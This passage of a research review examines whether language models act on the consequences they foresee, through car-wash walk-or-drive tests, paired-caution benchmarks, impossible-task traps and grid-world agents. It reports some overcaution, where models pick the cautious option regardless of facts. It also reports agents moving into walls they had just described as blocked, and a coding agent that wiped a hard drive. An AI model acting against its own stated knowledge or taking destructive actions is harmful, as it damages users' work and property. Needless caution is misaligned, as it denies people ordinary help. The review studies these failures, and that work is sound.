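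LeWAM's gain also suggests that the reactive policies LeCun contrasts with planning are useful inside a planner. The policy proposes sensible actions, so the world model has fewer bad ones to reject. Fu and colleagues found that planning this way was more than 30 times as fast as LeWorldModel's random search.

### No common test

None of these studies compares a robot that writes its reasoning with one that searches a world model on the same tasks. Octo was tested in both the 2024 robot trials and the V-JEPA 2 trials, but its results can't be used to compare the two approaches because the arms, objects and additional training differed. Octo also received written instructions in one set of trials and goal images in the other.

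Whether the goal is given in words or as an image matters a great deal. When told to put the edible object in the bowl, OpenVLA succeeded in 25% of trials from the familiar camera angle without written reasoning and 88% with it. V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel can't take that instruction because their goals have to be images, and whoever supplies the image has already decided which object is edible. However, a written trace specifies only one movement and doesn't predict its effects.

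The two approaches might work well together. The plan line of a trace lists the kind of intermediate steps that people had to give V-JEPA 2 as images. A language model could propose those steps, and a learned predictor could work out which movements achieve them. The V-JEPA 2 developers suggest linking their world model to language models so that people can give it goals in words.

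## Whether a foreseen consequence changes the model's decision

The last requirement for consequence modelling is that the model's choice depends on its predictions, and a model can predict an action's effects correctly without meeting it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls this a "knowing-doing gap" and measures knowing and doing separately. The model first calculates a score for each available action, based on past rewards plus a bonus for rarely tried actions, and then picks one. The gap appears when the model calculates the scores correctly but doesn't pick the action with the highest score. Google's Gemma 2 27B got the scores roughly right, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the gap.

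Everyday decisions have no scores, so researchers have to infer from the choice, or from the text around it, whether the model took a consequence into account.

### A car wash 50 metres away

In February 2026, a question spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? The four chat assistants in the original post all recommended walking, the mistake LeCun cites.

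*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) writes the question as a formal planning problem. The car must be at the car wash to be washed, and it starts at home, so any valid plan has to move it.

| Option | Predicted state on arrival | Washing possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | owner at the car wash; car at home | No |
| Drive | owner and car at the car wash | Yes |

This takes one step of prediction and almost no physics, so neither accumulated errors nor a misread video can explain a wrong answer.

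In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to models from all the large developers. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 42 of the 53 wrongly chose walking. Over ten runs each, five models were right every time and 33 were never right. The article recommends adding context to prompts as a remedy, and Opper, the company behind the test, sells tools for doing this as well as access to language models.

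Opper also had a polling firm put the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving. In the article's results, 46 of the models did worse than that, although its text gives the number as 48. A single wrong answer proves little, since more than a quarter of the people chose walking, and presumably all of them know that a car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned.

Some of the models' reasons included the decisive fact. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, mentioned that the owner might need to drive the car into the wash anyway, but still recommended walking. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on the single run, arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the next ten runs it made the same argument but chose walking every time, so the argument can't be what decided its answer.

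### Short reasons and long reasoning

Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that the models that fail are typically small ones or have "thinking" switched off. Opper's results support him only in part:

| Correct answers in ten runs | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 8 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 2 |
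| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 4 | 0 |

The difference for Grok is too large to be due to chance, but the one for Kimi could be. Sonar Pro's four correct answers rested on the calorie argument, so its reasoning version didn't lose much. The standard and reasoning versions are also offered separately and may not be the same model with reasoning turned on or off. Even the standard versions had to write a short reason.

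A model can also reach the right answer during longer reasoning and then abandon it. The blogger chorrocks describes an example in *The Carwash Test, Part II*. DeepSeek R1 worked out that the car had to be at the car wash, then started treating the question as a riddle and ended with "walk". One trace on a personal blog shows only that this can happen.

The viral question is now a poor test because, according to Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, models have since learned it from the online discussion. Similar questions are still useful. *BrainBench* (2026) contains 20 categories of trick question, and its eight models scored lowest, averaging 40.0%, on the category in which a short distance distracts from the need to bring an object along.

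### A couch and a lamp

A model could also answer "drive" because it had merely learned that driving is the safe reply to walk-or-drive questions. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks for this with a paired test, much like the matched scenes of sliding objects in Physion++. Someone who goes to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk, so a model that takes the car's position into account should change its answer to "walk".

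Li and colleagues' benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 such pairs. In one, the only change is from "couch" to "lamp". People prefer the easy option for the lamp, but the more cautious option is right for the couch because it is too heavy to carry. Five people judged each version, and a pair was kept only if at least four agreed on each answer and the edit changed the answer. Li and colleagues fixed the questions and the main analysis before testing any model.

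They then calculated each model's selectivity:

$$S = P(\text{cautious choice} \mid \text{constraint applies}) - P(\text{cautious choice} \mid \text{constraint removed})$$

A model that always makes the cautious choice gets every constraint question right, but its selectivity is $1 - 1 = 0$. Claude Opus 4.6 made the cautious choice in 100% of its answers when the constraint applied and in 18% when it didn't, so its selectivity is $1.00 - 0.18 = 0.82$. The table shows seven of the ten models. The last column covers the 16 pairs that resemble the car wash, in which an object must be at the destination.

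| | Cautious when the constraint applies | Cautious when it doesn't | Selectivity | Correct when an object must be there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
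| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | – |

The ten models scored between 0.410 and 0.876, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above the human raters. But the margins of error for the top four models all include the human score. The human score is also somewhat too high, because the same ratings decided which questions stayed in the benchmark.

Ordinary accuracy makes every model look better than paired scoring does. If one counts both versions equally, the overstatement is

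$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{unneeded caution} - \text{missed constraints})$$

or about nine percentage points for Opus, which drops from first place to fourth.

In practice, however, one of these errors does more harm than the other. Someone who walks to have the car washed has wasted the trip, but someone who drives to buy a gift card still gets it. A planner that is unsure whether a constraint applies can therefore sensibly take the precaution. Selectivity weights both errors equally, so it measures whether the answer depends on the fact, not how much harm a wrong answer would do.

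By that stricter standard of harm, models still did worst on questions of the car-wash type, where an object has to be at the destination. They were right 73% of the time on these questions, compared with an average of 92% to nearly 100% for the other kinds of constraint, such as a shop that doesn't offer the service. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models recommended driving in only 46% of answers on average.

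A separate set of 500 less tightly controlled questions gave similar results. Across 14 models, accuracy was 61.5% when an object had to be present and 82% to 93% for other constraints. On 19 scenarios that Li and colleagues wrote in three versions, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as they weakened the misleading cue, for example by making the destination further away. The constraint was equally binding in each version, so weakening the cue shouldn't have changed accuracy if the models' answers had depended only on the constraint.

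Selectivity is evidence only about what a model chooses. A model could score well because it has learned separate habits for couches and lamps, and Li and colleagues make no claim about what the models compute. Low selectivity is more informative because it means the model often makes the same choice despite a fact that changes the outcome.

### Answers without any reasoning

The part of the study that looks most like a direct measurement of decision-making doesn't test chain of thought. Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven open models. They inserted "Final:" straight after the question and computed

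$$s(d) = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

for each distance $d$. A positive score means that the model prefers walking. The models generated no text, so the score reflects what they compute in a single pass.

If the constraint decided the answer, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance. Instead, it falls gradually, in much the same way as the score for going out for coffee:

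$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a roughly constant shift towards driving. For Qwen3-32B, the shift is −2.9, which multiplies the odds of driving by about 18. That sounds like a lot, but the model starts with such a strong preference for short walks that it still favours walking to the car wash until the distance reaches 2 kilometres. For coffee, it switches at 5 kilometres.

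Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the car-wash question. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six, but only because its preference for walking is weak in general, and its score also falls with distance.

These single-pass scores poorly predict how the models answer when they can write freely. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving on 16 of 18 questions about car washes, petrol stations and tyre shops. When it could write freely, it got only 32% of the questions where the object must be there right in the 500-question set, and it was right in one of ten runs in Opper's test. Qwen3.5-27B preferred driving on none of the 18 questions but got 78% right in the 500-question set. The questions and prompts differ, so these results don't isolate the effect of reasoning, and Li and colleagues state that they didn't vary the amount of reasoning in their paired tests.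 Whether a longer chain of thought raises selectivity therefore remains open.

The closest they come is telling four models to "think step by step" before answering. Selectivity changed by between −0.013 and +0.009, which is indistinguishable from no effect. But one of the four, DeepSeek R1, reasons before every answer anyway. The models also had to put their choice on the first line of the visible reply, so the instruction could hardly make a model think first unless it reasoned before that reply.

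### Noticing the problem and carrying on

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) looked for models that notice a problem and ignore it. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests that can't succeed. One asks how many trips it takes to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, and gives the walking speed, the maximum load and the charge per trip. Another asks how much change a supermarket will give someone who pays with tokens from an amusement park.

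The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, and eight models avoided it in less than 30%. These percentages partly reflect how the cases were selected, because Wu and colleagues had a program rewrite the requests and kept versions that made a strong model fail. The strong models used for this selection were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which are among the 12. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often models give impossible advice.

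A language model graded the responses and separated those that never mentioned the problem from those that mentioned it early and did the calculation anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86% of the cases where it had mentioned the problem, and Kimi K2 in 82%. These figures leave out cases in which the model mentioned the problem at once and declined. With those cases included, the published rates imply a compliance rate of about 56% for both models.

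That is still more than half, but going along with the plan isn't always a bad decision. A reply counts as a failure here if it warns the user that sand will run out of the funnel and then calculates the number of trips as asked, even though the user would know that the plan doesn't work. Going along would be a worse decision if the model had to carry the sand itself.

To find out whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge, Wu and colleagues retested the cases in which four of them had noticed the problem but complied anyway. This time they left out the story and the numbers and asked only whether the central claim was feasible. The models answered correctly in 90% to 97% of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the framing of the request suppresses knowledge the models have. The models had already mentioned the problem the first time, so for these cases the conclusion is almost true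 by definition. It would be much stronger if it also covered the responses that never raised the problem, but they didn't retest those.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closer to testing whether a stated prediction affects the model's choice. They instructed GLM-5.1 to begin with a one-sentence verdict on whether the task was physically possible, explain any obstacle and stop there. The share of responses that completely ignored the problem fell from 27.1% to 0.2%, but the model avoided the trap in only 43.8% of cases. In more than half of its responses, it apparently raised the problem, at the start or later, but still failed to decline properly. A looser instruction to check first whether the tools and conditions were suitable worked better, raising avoidance from 25.9% to 57.4%.

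However, every request in SaliTrap is impossible. A model has to identify the problem to avoid the trap, so a bare refusal doesn't count. But a model that also objected to feasible requests would score no lower. Without a matching set of feasible requests, the improvement could come from better judgement or from a greater readiness to object.

### Stating the goal first

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tried to find out which part of a prompt makes a model choose driving to a car wash 100 metres away. Jo ran 20 trials per prompt with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

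| Prompt | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 0 of 20 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role, plus facts about the user and the parked car | 6 of 20 |
| Role, plus the STAR steps | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR steps and facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 of 20 |

STAR stands for situation, task, action and result, which the model has to describe in that order. These steps closely resemble consequence modelling, but the model describes the result only after choosing the action, so the result cannot guide the choice unless the model goes back and reconsiders it.

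Jo attributes the improvement to the task step. In all 17 correct answers, the stated task was about getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it was about the person. This fits the idea that later tokens build on what the model has written, but the model may have written "get the car there" because it was already likely to answer correctly. One could distinguish between these explanations by replacing the task sentence in a correct trace with one about the person and letting the model continue.

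Giving the model facts alone helped much less. When told that the car was parked in the driveway, it still recommended walking in 14 of 20 trials. In roughly a tenth of all the failures, the answer even stated that the car had to be at the car wash.

The benefit depended on the rest of the prompt. In Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials with the short STAR prompt. When Jo put the same steps into the coaching tool's own prompt of more than 60 lines, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. The long prompt also included instructions to lead with specifics and keep most answers between 30 and 60 words.

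In one reply, the model first wrote that the short answer was to walk, then went through the STAR steps, found that the car had to be there, and recommended driving. Jo concludes that the long prompt makes the model commit to an answer before it reasons. That explains this reply well, but in the set with no correct answers, no response mentioned the need for the car. The word limit may have left too little room to work that out.

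In the other profile, seven of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be there, but only two of those clearly recommended driving. Another four recommended driving without mentioning it. The exact numbers mean little because there were so few trials and the search for phrases was automatic. Still, a response in this set could evidently state the consequence or make the right choice without doing the other.

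### Fixes that only add caution

Neither of Jo's studies included a version in which walking was the right answer, so STAR might have just made the model favour driving. Li and colleagues tested three prompts on their pairs with GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1. The first was the "think step by step" instruction, the second was to list the conditions for reaching the goal, and the third, which is closest to STAR, was to break the goal down into steps or resources.

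Only one of the 12 combinations produced an improvement in selectivity that was still significant after correction for multiple tests. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised its score by 0.041. The same instruction lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 0.056, but that change wasn't significant after the correction. Telling GPT-5.4 to list conditions left its accuracy almost unchanged when the constraint applied, but made it choose the cautious option about five percentage points more often when the constraint was absent.

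A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, in effect to simulate an alternative. This cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. Imagining a consequence did change the model's decisions here, but it made them worse, because the model began to answer as if the imagined obstacle were real.

These results show that a rise from 0% to 85% on questions with one right answer can't establish that a model has become better at taking consequences into account. They don't refute Jo's results, because Li and colleagues didn't test STAR itself or use either of Jo's models for these prompts, and the rule that the choice comes first may have weakened the prompts.

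Adding one relevant sentence to the question helped more. When the added sentence said outright that the couch was far too heavy to carry, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. An irrelevant sentence about the couch's colour had almost no effect. In these cases the models mostly chose correctly once the text stated the obstacle, so they had probably usually failed because they hadn't identified it. Jo's facts about the parked car helped less, perhaps because the model still had to work out what they meant for the trip.

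### Agents that act against what they know

When a model gives advice, the user can catch a mistake before acting on it, but an agent carries out its own choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies a model that moves through a small grid with walls, a key and a door, and writes out its reasoning before each move. In three failures printed in the paper, the model correctly reported that its chosen direction was blocked, then moved into the wall.

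Before the agent reasoned, probes of its hidden states identified with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open. After reasoning, just before the move, their accuracy was 89.5% for the key and 88.6% for the door. But a statistical model that infers which states the agent prefers predicted more of its moves from the hidden states after reasoning (45.2%) than before (29.2%). So reasoning may bring the agent's choice more into line with its preferences while making some facts about the present state harder to decode from the hidden states.

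A model can also fail to use information that is in its hidden states but that it never writes down. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), Qwen 2.5 7B read medical cases written by physicians, some of which described a hazard. Given one hazardous and one harmless case, a probe of the hidden states would rank the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time. The model's answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper reports a 53-point gap between these figures, which is misleading because ranking two cases is easier than deciding about each separately. The model was also small and is now old. Even so, it missed more than half of the hazards, although its hidden states distinguished them from harmless cases almost perfectly.

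The coding agent that LeCun mentions, which wiped a hard drive by mistake, may not have predicted what the command would delete, or it may have predicted the deletion and run the command anyway. A better world model would help only in the first case. In the second, an outside program can make the action depend on the prediction, as in the online-shopping experiment where a purchase went through only if the simulated result was a success.
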